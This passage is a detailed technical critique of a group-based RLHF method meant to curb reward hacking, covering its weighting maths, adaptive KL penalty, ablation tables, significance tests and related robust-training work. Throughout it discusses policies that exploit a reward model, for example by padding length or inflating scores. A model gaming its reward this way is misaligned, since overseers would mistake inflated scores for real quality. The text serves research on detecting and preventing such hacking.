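| Gap penalty, $\beta = 1$ | 2 | −0.50 | 1.50 |
| Group DRO | any above 0 | 0 | 1 |

At a gap of 2, Zheng and colleagues' chosen coefficient of 0.01 hardly changes the objective. At $\beta = 1$, the easy group's weight is negative, so the objective improves when the policy does worse on easy data. Group DRO lies between these cases because it ignores the easy group but never rewards worse performance on it (its weights approach those in the table over many steps). Zheng and colleagues tried only one value above 0.1, $\beta = 1$, and report that the model performed poorly with it.

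The earlier work deliberately allowed negative weights. Krueger and colleagues also proposed a minimax version, which maximises a weighted sum of losses with weights that can go as low as a chosen minimum. A minimum of zero gives group DRO. With two groups and a minimum of −0.5, the better group gets a weight of −0.5 and the worse one gets 1.5, the same as under the variance penalty at $\beta = 1$ and $d = 2$. The minimax weights stay at these values until the gap closes, whereas the variance penalty's weights move towards equality as the gap shrinks. Krueger and colleagues found the variance version simpler and more stable.

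A ratio of 0.51 to 0.49 gives the hard group only 4 per cent more weight than the easy group, which does almost nothing to correct the neglect of hard prompts. With a pass-or-fail reward and no rescaling, the gradient on a prompt solved 2 per cent of the time is about thirteen times smaller than on one solved half the time. To offset that difference fully, $\beta d$ would have to be about 0.85, which at $\beta = 0.01$ means a gap of about 85.

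Such a gap is possible because $d$ is not in the reward model's units. Zheng and colleagues normalise the reward model's scores and clip them at 5. Leaving the KL charge aside, two groups could then differ by at most 10 points, and the weights could move no further than 0.45 and 0.55. But their formula for the return of a response adds up a term for every token:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t,$$

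where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the token it chose, and $R_t$ is the return from that token onwards. They do not discount later rewards, and responses can run to 512 tokens. If the score arrives at the last token, as is usual in RLHF, then $R_t$ is roughly the final score at every position. Take responses of 200 tokens with an average token probability of 0.7. A score of 1 gives a return of 140 and a score of 0.5 gives 70, so half a point of reward becomes a gap of 70. The weights are then 0.15 and 0.85. If the code averages over tokens instead, the gap is 0.35 and the weights barely differ from one half. The same value of $\beta$ can therefore stand for a strong penalty or almost none, and nobody should carry it over to another implementation without measuring $d$.

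Because the return is summed over tokens, a long response has a higher return than a short one with the same positive score, and a lower return if the score is negative. More predictable tokens also raise the return when the score is positive. Part of the gap between groups may therefore come from length and predictability instead of quality. *Secrets of RLHF* found that over-optimised responses grew longer and more predictable, so the formula could exaggerate a hacked group's advantage. This would strengthen the penalty against that group, but would also penalise good long answers.

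The weights also depend on group size. If a share $s$ of the data is easy, they become $s - \beta d/2$ for the easy group and $1 - s + \beta d/2$ for the hard group. With 90 per cent easy data, $\beta = 0.01$ and $d = 2$, they are 0.89 and 0.11, so a small hard group still has little influence, whereas group DRO would give it all the weight. The penalty has more effect on a small group of extreme scores, because the variance counts both groups equally whatever their size. Suppose nine trajectories have a return of 1 and the tenth has a return of 9. Splitting them into equal halves gives a gap of at most 1.6, while isolating the tenth gives a gap of 8. The classifier therefore isolates the tenth trajectory, and at $\beta = 0.01$ that trajectory's weight falls from 0.10 to 0.06. This is a useful defence if the response has exploited the reward model, but it also means the policy learns less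 from a response that is just very good.

### When the penalty lowers the easy group

A gap can close because the worse group improves or because the better group gets worse. Ethicists call the second outcome levelling down. It was necessary in Coloured MNIST, because the better training accuracy depended on colour and would not have lasted. But Krueger and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish a group the model has not yet learned from one that is inherently noisy, and that it can "force the model to make equally bad predictions everywhere". It performed poorly in their own tests with unequal noise. The same problem arises in RLHF when no answer to a group of prompts scores well, either because the task is impossible or because the reward model scores all answers to those prompts low. Training cannot raise that group's scores, so the gap can close only if other groups get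 worse.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, make the same objection for language models. They want a model to behave consistently when the same underlying request appears in different forms. A multiple-choice version has an answer that a program can check, while an open-ended version needs a learned judge, which the policy can exploit. If $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses on the two versions, meaning their negative rewards, then the gradient of a variance penalty is proportional to

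$$(L_1 - L_2)(\nabla L_1 - \nabla L_2).$$

When the first version is easier, $L_1 - L_2$ is negative, so a step that reduces the variance includes a component that increases $L_1$. This component narrows the gap by making the model worse at the version with the dependable check.

This derivation covers only the penalty, but the full objective also includes the average, which has the opposite effect on the easy group. The weights above show which effect is larger. As long as $\beta d$ is below 1, the easy group's weight stays positive, so a decline there never improves the objective by itself. The penalty only changes how large a decline on easy data a gain on hard data can offset. With weights of 0.49 on easy data and 0.51 on hard data, a gain of 1 on hard data outweighs a loss of up to 1.04 on easy data. With weights of 0.15 and 0.85, it outweighs a loss of up to 5.7. Strict levelling down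 begins when $d$ exceeds $1/\beta$, which is 100 at the setting that Zheng and colleagues used.

*RVPO* (2026) penalises variance between a response's objectives rather than between groups of prompts, but it raises the related concern that a squared penalty grows without limit as disagreement increases. A soft minimum, which is a smooth version of taking the worst value, avoids this, and its weights never become negative. When *RVPO* varied the penalty coefficient on medical questions, performance rose and fell irregularly, but it ran each setting only once.

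The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to make the penalty one-sided. They choose the version with the checkable answer as an anchor and treat its current loss as a constant when calculating the gradient of the penalty. For every other version $c$, the penalty is

$$\big(L_c - \mathrm{sg}[L_{\text{anchor}}]\big)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{sg}$, for stop-gradient, marks the quantity held constant. The penalty can now change only the open-ended versions. It pushes their reward up when they fall below the anchor and down when they rise above it, because Wang and colleagues take an open-ended score above the anchor as a sign of reward hacking. Combined with GRPO and tested on safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, the method improved accuracy across versions of the same task by 12.71 per cent over the baselines, and consistency on unfamiliar data by 33.49 per cent.

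One could modify the method of Zheng and colleagues in the same way, by holding the easy group's return constant. That would prevent levelling down, but it would also make the easy group the standard for the hard one. Wang and colleagues can trust their anchor because a program checks its answers. According to Zheng and colleagues, the policy is most likely to have inflated its score on the easy group, so using that group as an anchor would push the hard group towards an inflated target.

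Some levelling down could be desirable if the easy group's scores are inflated, but a lower score does not necessarily mean less hacking. Suppose an easy answer scores highly because it is both correct and padded. Removing either the padding or part of the correct content lowers the score. A negative weight rewards both changes equally, because the gap penalty does not distinguish the genuine part of a score from the inflated part, and training will favour whichever change lowers the score faster.

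### The adaptive KL penalty

The second part of the method is the group-dependent KL penalty. Zheng and colleagues define the total reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

$$r(x,y) - \eta\, p(g_{\text{high}} \mid x,y)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $p(g_{\text{high}} \mid x,y)$ is the classifier's probability that the trajectory belongs to the group with the highest return. They want the constraint to be strongest where returns are already high, to prevent reward hacking.

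Zheng and colleagues use a base coefficient $\eta$ of 0.05. A trajectory with a probability of 0.9 of being in the best group gets a coefficient of 0.045, and one with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.01. Since a probability cannot exceed one, the adaptive penalty cannot exceed the fixed one at the same $\eta$. Their slides call the penalty on the best group "larger", but it is larger only than the penalty on the other group. If the two groups have equal average probability, the average coefficient is 0.025, half the fixed value. With ten such groups it would be about 0.005. Constraining easy data more tightly than ordinary PPO does would also require a higher $\eta$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the two trajectories would get 0.09 and 0.02.

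Comparing the adaptive penalty with a fixed one at the same $\eta$ therefore tests both the difference in penalty between groups and the weaker average constraint. Using a fixed penalty of about 0.025 would separate the two effects. They need separating because Gao and colleagues found that, in their PPO runs, the true reward depended on how far the policy had moved and not on the penalty used. On that result, an adaptive penalty amounts to stopping early on easy data and late on hard data. It would protect against over-optimisation on easy data only if the policy moved less there than under the fixed penalty.

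For hard prompts the extra freedom can be considerable. In the earlier example, the prompt has a success rate of 0.02 and good responses score only 0.1 more than bad ones. With a fixed coefficient of 0.05, the policy that maximises the penalised reward succeeds 13 per cent of the time. If every response to this prompt has a probability of 0.2 of being in the best group, the coefficient is 0.01 and the best attainable success rate is 99.8 per cent. Training may still be too slow to reach that rate, because the looser penalty does not enlarge the small gradient. By the same calculation, if the reward model is wrong and the response that scores 0.1 more is the worse one, the looser penalty lets the policy move almost entirely to that response.

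The KL penalty also affects the measured gap. Suppose two trajectories with the probabilities above, 0.9 and 0.2, both have a KL divergence of 10. The penalty is 0.45 for the first and 0.10 for the second. Step 4 of the algorithm calculates group returns after subtracting this penalty, so the measured gap between the groups shrinks by 0.35 in reward units even if the responses are no different. A narrowing gap during training is therefore partly a result of this subtraction, and evidence that the policy has improved on hard data has to come from the hard group's reward before the KL penalty.

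### Hard prompts or poor responses?

Both parts of the method depend on the classifier finding hard prompts. But the classifier groups trajectories, which contain the response as well as the prompt, and it is trained to separate high returns from low ones, whatever causes the difference. Suppose an easy prompt has two responses with returns of 2 and 0, and a hard prompt has two with returns of 1 and −1. Grouping by prompt gives averages of 1 and 0, a gap of 1. Grouping the better response to each prompt together gives averages of 1.5 and −0.5, a gap of 2. The classifier's objective therefore favours the second split, in which the "hard" group contains the worse response to each prompt.

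This would work against the purpose of the method. The one good response to the hard prompt would count as easy data, so the objective would give it less weight and a stronger KL penalty, although training most needs to reinforce that response. The poor response to the easy prompt would get more weight and a looser constraint. The extra weight would make the policy abandon the poor response faster, which helps it avoid bad answers in general but does not direct effort to the prompts that ordinary RLHF neglects.

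Creager and colleagues found the same tendency in classification. They showed that a simple way to maximise their measure is to split the examples into two groups by label. When the reference model is very confident, this split is related to one that separates the model's errors from its correct predictions. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the inferred groups matched the errors and correct predictions exactly. Using these groups still raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6 to 67.0 per cent, compared with 69.8 per cent for group DRO with the true groups. However, the errors in CivilComments were identified using labels, and RLHF has no such label to show whether a low return is an error.

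A split can also exist when the model has learned no shortcut. When Creager and colleagues reduced the share of wrong labels in Coloured MNIST below 10 per cent, ordinary training was enough for the model to learn shape. Group inference then failed, because it depends on a reference model that has learned the wrong feature. The classifier in RLHF will likewise find some way to divide the data by return even when the policy is not exploiting anything, and the penalty will then act on ordinary differences in difficulty.

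*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) examines when invariant features can be learned without given groups. Its method infers the groups from auxiliary information about each example, and the paper derives conditions on that information that are necessary and sufficient, in a fairly general setting, for identifying the invariant features. The classifier of Zheng and colleagues receives no auxiliary information beyond the trajectory. A prompt's topic or source dataset might serve as that information, though neither is guaranteed to meet the conditions.

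The learning curves that Zheng and colleagues present, with a fast, unsteady group and a slow, stable one, could arise whether the groups represent prompts or the quality of responses. Checking would be simple because they sampled eight responses to each prompt. All eight should usually fall in the same group if the groups represent prompts, but should often be split between groups if they represent response quality. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the eight are split. Averaging the classifier's probability over the eight responses, or giving it only the prompt, would force it to group by prompt. The difficulty bins of Panaganti and colleagues already do so.

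## Did the gap penalty reduce reward hacking in its own experiments?

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested their full method, which combines the gap penalty with the adaptive KL penalty, on the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Both people and GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's responses to those of a model trained with ordinary PPO more often than the reverse. But a model can give better responses without hacking its reward any less. The experiments measured hacking only indirectly.

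The experiments trained models for two tasks, general dialogue and summarisation. For dialogue, supervised fine-tuning used 52,000 conversations that users shared on ShareGPT.com, and the human preferences came from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which has 161,000 training examples about helpfulness and harmlessness. For summarisation, the model first learned from 123,169 Reddit posts with summaries written by people. The preference data consisted of pairs of summaries with the preferred one marked.

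The experiments compared the method with four alternatives: the supervised model, PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with a fixed KL penalty, and DPO, which trains directly on preference comparisons. Human evaluators chose the more useful, more harmless and higher-quality response without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-4 also judged the pairs, in random order and with instructions to ignore length. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that the method won and lost; the rest were ties.

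| Opponent | Judge | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | GPT-4 | 58.9 / 19.8 | 39.6 / 7.7 | 77.8 / 9.8 |
| Supervised model | Human | 57.4 / 17.3 | 38.5 / 12.1 | 74.3 / 14.3 |
| PPO without KL | GPT-4 | 58.2 / 16.5 | 40.1 / 4.8 | 46.3 / 32.2 |
| PPO without KL | Human | 65.8 / 8.4 | 38.0 / 9.5 | 44.2 / 30.8 |
| PPO with KL | GPT-4 | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
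| PPO with KL | Human | 38.7 / 25.8 | 28.5 / 10.8 | 37.1 / 20.2 |
| DPO | GPT-4 | 29.6 / 29.5 | 33.2 / 13.9 | 30.4 / 21.5 |
| DPO | Human | 30.5 / 26.5 | 30.3 / 13.2 | 32.1 / 22.3 |

PPO with a KL penalty is the standard form of RLHF, so it is the most important baseline. GPT-4 preferred the new method to it by 14 to 23 percentage points, and people preferred it by 13 to 18. GPT-4 called 63.8 per cent of the pairs on helpful prompts a tie, so the method's lead there comes from about a third of the comparisons. On harmful prompts, DPO did as well as the new method according to GPT-4 and only slightly worse according to people.

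### Prompts from other sources

If the gap penalty stops a policy from relying on shortcuts, the method's advantage should grow on data unlike the training data. Zheng and colleagues tested this with harmful questions from another dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and with news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail in place of Reddit posts. They report that the method beat most baselines more often than it had on data like the training data. On summaries, however, its win rate against the supervised model and DPO fell slightly.

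The only comparison they give figures for in the text is with PPO without a KL penalty. The method's summaries lost 32.2 per cent of those comparisons on Reddit posts but only 12.8 per cent on news articles. They take this as further evidence that the method generalises well, but a head-to-head result can also improve because the other model gets worse. A policy trained without a KL penalty can move far from its starting point, so it may well perform badly on unfamiliar text. The small decline against the supervised model fits this explanation better than a general improvement in the new method's summaries.

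The published examples include one news story, about a man who pulled a driver from a car hanging over a cliff. The new method summarised it clearly and accurately, but PPO with a KL penalty produced a garbled summary in which the rescuer hacks at a window while the driver tries to escape. One example cannot show how common such differences were.

### Which part of the method helped?

Three further tests each changed one part of the method. Each used PPO with a fixed KL penalty as the opponent and GPT-4 as the judge. The full method used a gap penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.01$ and two groups.

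| Version | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| Adaptive KL penalty only | 31.1 / 30.1 | 23.4 / 19.5 | 29.3 / 24.4 |
| Gap penalty with fixed KL penalty | 35.2 / 28.5 | 24.6 / 9.2 | 31.3 / 22.9 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 34.4 / 24.4 | 27.1 / 8.6 | 28.9 / 30.8 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 37.0 / 25.6 | 27.0 / 7.4 | 29.9 / 28.8 |
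| $\beta = 1$ | 27.4 / 36.9 | 21.6 / 11.2 | 23.7 / 33.3 |
| Three groups | 46.6 / 19.6 | 34.2 / 8.2 | 33.7 / 19.0 |
| Five groups | 47.6 / 20.5 | 35.1 / 11.8 | 27.6 / 17.0 |
| Ten groups | 47.6 / 16.2 | 35.1 / 11.4 | 33.4 / 26.1 |

The clearest evidence for the gap penalty comes from the version that combined it with a fixed KL penalty. This version won more often than it lost on all three tasks, by 6.7 points on harmful prompts, 15.4 on helpful prompts and 8.4 on summaries. Its KL coefficient was the same for every group, so a looser constraint on the policy cannot easily explain these leads.

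The adaptive KL penalty's benefit may come from a looser constraint overall, because its average coefficient is lower than the fixed one. Zheng and colleagues attribute the benefit to the extra freedom on challenging samples, but they report no run with a uniformly lower coefficient, which might have worked just as well. On its own, the adaptive penalty had little effect on harmful prompts, winning 31.1 per cent of comparisons and losing 30.1 per cent. It led by 3.9 and 4.9 percentage points on the other two tasks.

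The results for $\beta$ partly contradict the accompanying text's claim that the method still outperformed PPO for values from 0.01 to 0.1. At 0.05 it lost more summary comparisons than it won, and at 0.1 it led by only 1.1 points. The text also describes performance above 0.1 as poor, but at $\beta = 1$ the method still won nearly twice as many helpfulness comparisons as it lost. The benefit on dialogue persists after a tenfold increase in the coefficient, while the benefit on summaries disappears at the next value tested.

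When $\beta = 0$, only the adaptive KL penalty is in effect. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.01 increased the lead on summaries from 4.9 to 16.4 points, but raising it further to 0.05 produced a deficit of 1.9 points. The best range may be narrow, or some of the movement may be chance. The main results use the value of $\beta$ that did best on all three tasks, and the sensitivity table repeats the same figures for it, so the choice could have inflated them. The paper reports no comparable search for the KL coefficient of ordinary PPO.

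Adding groups had opposite effects on the two tasks. Going from two groups to ten raised the lead on harmful prompts from 14.5 to 31.4 points but reduced the lead on summaries from 16.4 to 7.3. The loss rate on summaries rose from 17.0 to 26.1 per cent between five groups and ten, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that the number of groups matters little beyond three.

Adding groups in this test also weakened the KL penalty, because the average adaptive coefficient shrinks as the number of groups grows. The ten-group policy was therefore much less constrained than the two-group policy, so any difference between their results could come from the weaker penalty, the finer grouping, or both.

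The table comparing different numbers of groups also has flaws. The figures for three groups on harmful prompts, including ties, add up to 89 per cent. The versions with five and ten groups have the same win rates on both dialogue tasks (47.6 and 35.1 per cent), although their losses differ. The ablation table gives 38.2 per cent ties for the full method on summaries, while the main table gives 48.2, and only the larger number makes the row add up to 100. None of these discrepancies changes the direction of a result, but they make it unwise to rely on small differences.

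### Comparison with group DRO and two simpler methods

Zheng and colleagues also put group DRO, Just Train Twice and the macro average into the same framework, with the classifier supplying the groups. Just Train Twice comes from classification, where Liu and colleagues introduced it in 2021. In its original form, one model trains on all the data, the method picks out the examples with high loss, and a final model then trains with more weight on those examples. Since a policy's responses keep changing, the version for RLHF drops the two rounds and instead adds a bonus for the worst group's return:

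$$\max_\theta\; \bar R(\theta) + 0.01 \min_g R_g(\theta),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average return over all the data. The macro average gives every group equal weight, however many responses it contains. With $M$ groups, the printed objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \bar R(\theta) - 0.01 \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_g R_g(\theta).$$

The minus sign is odd, because it tells the policy to lower the macro average that the method is supposed to raise.

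The next table gives each method's results against PPO with a KL penalty, again with GPT-4 as the judge. The second column shows how each printed objective splits the total weight between the easy and hard groups when they are the same size. These shares are calculated from the formulas and do not come from the paper.

| Method | Easy / hard weight | Harmful prompts | Helpful prompts | Summaries |
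|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap penalty | depends on the gap | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| Group DRO | 0 / 1 | 31.0 / 21.7 | 20.9 / 13.6 | 25.9 / 22.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.495 / 0.505 | 32.1 / 20.1 | 23.4 / 10.6 | 27.9 / 23.2 |
| Macro average | 0.50 / 0.50 | 26.6 / 28.1 | 15.5 / 30.2 | 19.3 / 41.2 |

Group DRO and Just Train Twice both beat ordinary PPO on every task, which gives some support to worst-group training in general. The gap penalty had the largest leads, but on harmful prompts much of its advantage disappears when ties are excluded. It and Just Train Twice each won 61 per cent of the remaining comparisons, and group DRO won 59 per cent. On helpful prompts the gap penalty was well ahead, with 81 per cent against 69 for Just Train Twice and 61 for group DRO.

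The paper does not make clear whether the other methods also had the adaptive KL penalty. If they used a fixed one, it is fairer to compare them with the version of the gap penalty that also used a fixed one. That version led PPO by 6.7 points on harmful prompts, compared with 9.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for Just Train Twice, but it remained ahead of both on the other tasks. The paper also does not say whether group DRO adjusted the group weights gradually, as Sagawa and colleagues did, or trained on the worst group at each step, which is less stable.

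The results for the two simpler methods are hard to reconcile with their formulas. Just Train Twice gives the hard group only 2 per cent more weight than the easy one, so it should behave almost like ordinary PPO, but it led by about 12 points on both dialogue tasks. The other method uses a macro average, which equals the ordinary average when the two groups are the same size, so its printed objective just multiplies the average return by 0.99. This should make almost no difference to training, but the policy lost to ordinary PPO by 22 points on summaries.

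The differences may come from chance variation between training runs. If so, that variation is about as large as the improvements attributed to the gap penalty. Zheng and colleagues report no repeated runs from which to measure it.

Another possibility is that the code puts the two terms of each objective on different scales, for instance by summing returns over tokens in the extra term while PPO works with normalised values. A coefficient of 0.01 could then have a large effect. If the code also contained the minus sign in the macro objective, that objective would then have trained the policy to earn less reward, and its poor results would be little evidence about equal weighting.

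Zheng and colleagues instead attribute the macro average's failure to reward hacking, which equal weighting does not prevent. But they did not measure hacking in that run, and the minus sign or chance variation could also explain the result.

### Did the method reduce hacking or just improve the responses?

Zheng and colleagues did not directly test whether the gap penalty reduced reward hacking. A direct test would need a gold-reward curve like the one in *InfoRM* (2024), which proposes a reward model designed to resist hacking. Zheng and colleagues' evidence about hacking comes from training curves, the distribution of reward scores and the failure of PPO without a KL penalty.

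PPO without a KL penalty did fail on dialogue. The paper reports that training became unstable on the Anthropic data and tended to produce meaningless outputs. Human judgements on harmful prompts also suggest that unpenalised PPO made responses worse than the supervised model's, since judges preferred the new method to unpenalised PPO by 57 points but to the supervised model by only 40. The new method avoided this failure, but a fixed KL penalty seems to have prevented much of it too, because the new method led PPO with that penalty by only 13 points. Unpenalised PPO did not fail this way on summaries, where it came much closer to the new method than the supervised model did.

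Under PPO, the return rises and then falls during training, whereas under the new method both the return and the reward rise and level off. Zheng and colleagues conclude that their method is more stable, and the training curves support that. The curves are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the return comes from the reward model's scores, and a policy that successfully exploited the reward model would have a rising return. A falling return means the policy is getting worse even at earning the proxy reward, which points to unstable training.

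The figures showing the training curves and reward distributions also label the baseline "PPO", which in the main results table means PPO without a KL penalty. If the label means the same in the figures, they do not compare the new method with standard RLHF.

Another curve plots reward against the KL divergence from the starting model. At the same divergence, training with the adaptive KL penalty produced more reward than training with the fixed one. Zheng and colleagues treat this as evidence that the adaptive penalty is better, but the curve again measures proxy reward. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty can raise the proxy reward at a given divergence without raising the gold reward, so this curve is not evidence that the adaptive penalty reduced hacking.

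The reward distributions are more suggestive. After training, the PPO model's scores had a long tail, while the new method's were close to a normal distribution. PPO scored higher on some samples but lower on average. The highest scores could belong to responses that exploited the reward model, since a similar tail accompanied over-optimisation in *Secrets of RLHF*, but they could also belong to very good responses. Asking people to judge a sample of these responses would have helped to settle this, but the paper includes no such test.

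The gap penalty would narrow the distribution of scores even if it worked as intended on a perfectly accurate reward model. More even scores therefore show that training optimised its objective, but not whether the high scores were inflated.

The best evidence that the new method improved true quality is that human judges preferred its responses to PPO's. Its average proxy reward was also higher in the reward distributions, so at least some of the extra reward reflected better responses. But the policy may have improved because it exploited the reward model less on easy prompts or because it learned more on hard ones. Breaking down the human judgements by the classifier's groups would help to distinguish these causes, since less hacking should improve responses in the easy group and less neglect should improve those in the hard group. The published comparisons divide the prompts by task instead.

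GPT-4's preferences are a less reliable guide, especially for summaries. GPT-4 was told to assess the potential harm of two responses, including any negative effect on the user or society, and then say which was better. The prompt for summaries did not include accuracy or completeness as criteria. Human judges, whose instructions also covered usefulness and quality, gave similar results on summaries, so the prompt's focus on harm probably did not determine the outcome.

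An emphasis on harm could matter more on harmful prompts, where a judge looking mainly for harm might favour a stock reply like the request to rephrase in Zheng and colleagues' slides. When asked for the easiest way to break into an empty house, the model trained with the new method replied, "That question is not appropriate for me to answer," and invited another question. This refusal is sensible but would suit almost any harmful prompt. Counting the model's different refusals would have shown whether it had learned a stock reply.

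Other examples suggest it had not, at least not everywhere. When a user asked for the best time to rob a Girl Scout cookie table, the model gave a specific answer. It first said that stealing would be easier late at night or in a less populated area, then strongly advised against it. A model trained using PPO with a KL penalty discussed the merits of robbing the table in the morning or evening without objecting. The first model's response is clearly better, though not entirely harmless.

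Length is also a concern because writing longer responses is one of the most common ways to exploit a reward model. Zheng and colleagues say that their model's responses contain more information, and several of the published examples are longer than the alternatives. The model's reply about fishtail braids, for example, is a neat numbered list, but it tells the user to divide the hair into three parts and cross the middle section over, which describes an ordinary braid. The instruction to ignore length gives only partial protection against a preference for answers that look thorough. Zheng and colleagues do not report average lengths or compare responses of similar length.

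The timing of the evaluation also limits what it can show. Over-optimisation develops during training, so a method may look better only because the method it was compared with was trained past its best point. If PPO in the gap-penalty study had already peaked, stopping it sooner might have reduced the gap penalty's lead without any change to the objective. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) handles this better by evaluating ten checkpoints for each method of reducing hacking, in an experiment that trained the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 with PPO.

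### Statistical significance

Zheng and colleagues report that their method's advantage is statistically significant against all four opponents, based on a chi-squared test of whether wins, ties and losses differ from an equal three-way split. But two equally good methods should have about equal wins and losses, with any number of ties. A method that lost every comparison would also differ significantly from an equal three-way split, so a significant result does not establish that a method is better.

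Against DPO, for example, the test gives a $p$-value of 0.014, yet the two methods were nearly level on harmful prompts. The paper does not state how many comparisons the judges made, but the published statistics allow a rough estimate. If the test combined human and GPT-4 judgements on harmful prompts only, the four statistics imply totals between 242 and 282. The totals implied for the other tasks vary far more between opponents, so the test probably covered only harmful prompts.

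With 250 judgements, the result against DPO would be about 75 wins, 105 ties and 70 losses. The low $p$-value comes mainly from the large number of ties. A test that compares only wins and losses gives a $p$-value of about 0.7, which is no evidence of a difference.

The same calculation supports the method against PPO with a KL penalty. Of an estimated 282 judgements, the method won about 112 and lost about 73. The $p$-value is near 0.005 if every judgement is independent. If people and GPT-4 judged the same responses and always agreed, the judgements would provide only half as much information, and the $p$-value would be about 0.04.

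For the remaining tasks, GPT-4 would have needed to make about 27 comparisons on helpful prompts and 74 on summaries for the leads over PPO with KL to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A study of this kind would normally use more, so chance in the choice of prompts probably does not explain the main result.

These calculations treat each trained model as fixed, so they do not account for differences between training runs, which the results for Just Train Twice and the macro average suggest could be large. Training each policy several times from different random seeds would measure those differences much better than collecting more judgements on a single policy.

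### Replications and related evidence

No one appears to have independently replicated Zheng and colleagues' results, and no later paper seems to have used the gap penalty as a baseline. The evidence for the penalty in RLHF therefore comes from the experiments above, which all used the same base model.

Research on invariant learning gives reasons for caution about the general approach. Zheng and colleagues cite *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) in support of using only two groups. That paper also describes failures of existing group invariant methods, and proposes a new method and criteria that groups should meet. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) later applied the idea to the reward model instead of the policy. It trains the reward model to give scores that do not depend on shortcuts,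 and reports better performance on unfamiliar data. This could reduce errors in the proxy reward, which the gap penalty does not correct.

The closest support for the reasoning behind the gap penalty comes from another ByteDance team. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, added five million prompts to an existing set of one million and found no improvement from PPO. Test scores peaked at around 3,500 training steps and then declined. The reward model compared each response with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that it rated the response as better. About 90 per cent of the new prompts scored above 0.5. The researchers read the responses and found that many high-scoring ones were worse than the reference and exploited the reward model. Hacking was more frequent and more severe at higher scores.

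Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, which they considered harder to learn from and less prone to hacking. They combined this selection with early training on mathematics and coding, and the resulting models, of about 25 and 150 billion parameters, outperformed PPO on the original prompts. They also normalised the scores within each subject area before selecting prompts, because the reward model's scores were distributed differently across areas. The gap penalty makes no such correction, so a difference in the reward model's scale can look like a difference in difficulty.

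In Shen and colleagues' study, unlike in the gap penalty experiments, people inspected the responses and directly linked high scores to hacking. That supports the view that prompts with high rewards deserve suspicion. It does not test the gap penalty, because Shen and colleagues removed high-scoring prompts before training and did not penalise differences in return between groups. A high score also meant that a response had beaten a strong reference answer, not that the prompt was easy.

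## What does worst-group training achieve on preference data?

Worst-group training can use human comparisons directly, without a reward model to identify which group is doing badly. This avoids a weakness of the gap penalty, which can treat a difference in the reward model's scale as a difference in performance. The methods below have improved results for the worst-off group or on unfamiliar data, but the experiments were designed to measure those improvements, not reward hacking.

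Most of the methods modify DPO, which treats the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training as its reward. DPO then adjusts the policy with the Bradley–Terry loss, so that preferred responses come to have higher rewards than rejected ones. In symbols, the loss on one comparison is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma(\lambda h), \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{good}} \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)},$$

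where $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient. At the start of training $h$ is zero, so every comparison has a loss of 0.69, whatever its difficulty. Differences between groups appear only as the policy learns some of them faster than others.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, write the name of the group into the prompt and minimise the DPO loss of whichever group is worst:

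$$\min_\pi \max_g\; L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g),$$

where $D_g$ is the set of comparisons from group $g$. Training uses the same kind of multiplicative weights as group DRO. Each step runs as follows.

1. The algorithm picks a group with probability proportional to its size, then picks one comparison from it.
2. It multiplies that group's weight by $e^{\eta\, \ell N/N_g}$, where $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the number in the group. It then rescales all the weights to sum to one.
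3. It takes a gradient step on the comparison, scaled by the group's new weight and by $N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ keeps small groups from losing influence. The algorithm picks a group with 20 per cent of the data a quarter as often as one with 80 per cent, but gives each comparison from the smaller group four times as much weight.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps, the average of the parameters over those steps has a worst-group loss within $O(T^{-1/2})$ of the lowest possible, so halving the error bound takes four times as many steps. The bound is looser when one group is very small. For the same number of groups, it is five times as large when the smallest group has 1 per cent of the data as when it has 25 per cent. The proof requires the loss to be convex, which it is when training changes only the model's last layer but not when it changes the whole network.

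They also prove that, for a given reward function, the policy that maximises the worst group's KL-penalised reward is also the optimal policy for ordinary RLHF. Because the prompt specifies the group, a fully flexible policy can give each group its best answers without making the answers for other groups worse. The robust objective makes a difference only when a limitation, such as a small model or a short training run, forces the policy to favour some groups over others.

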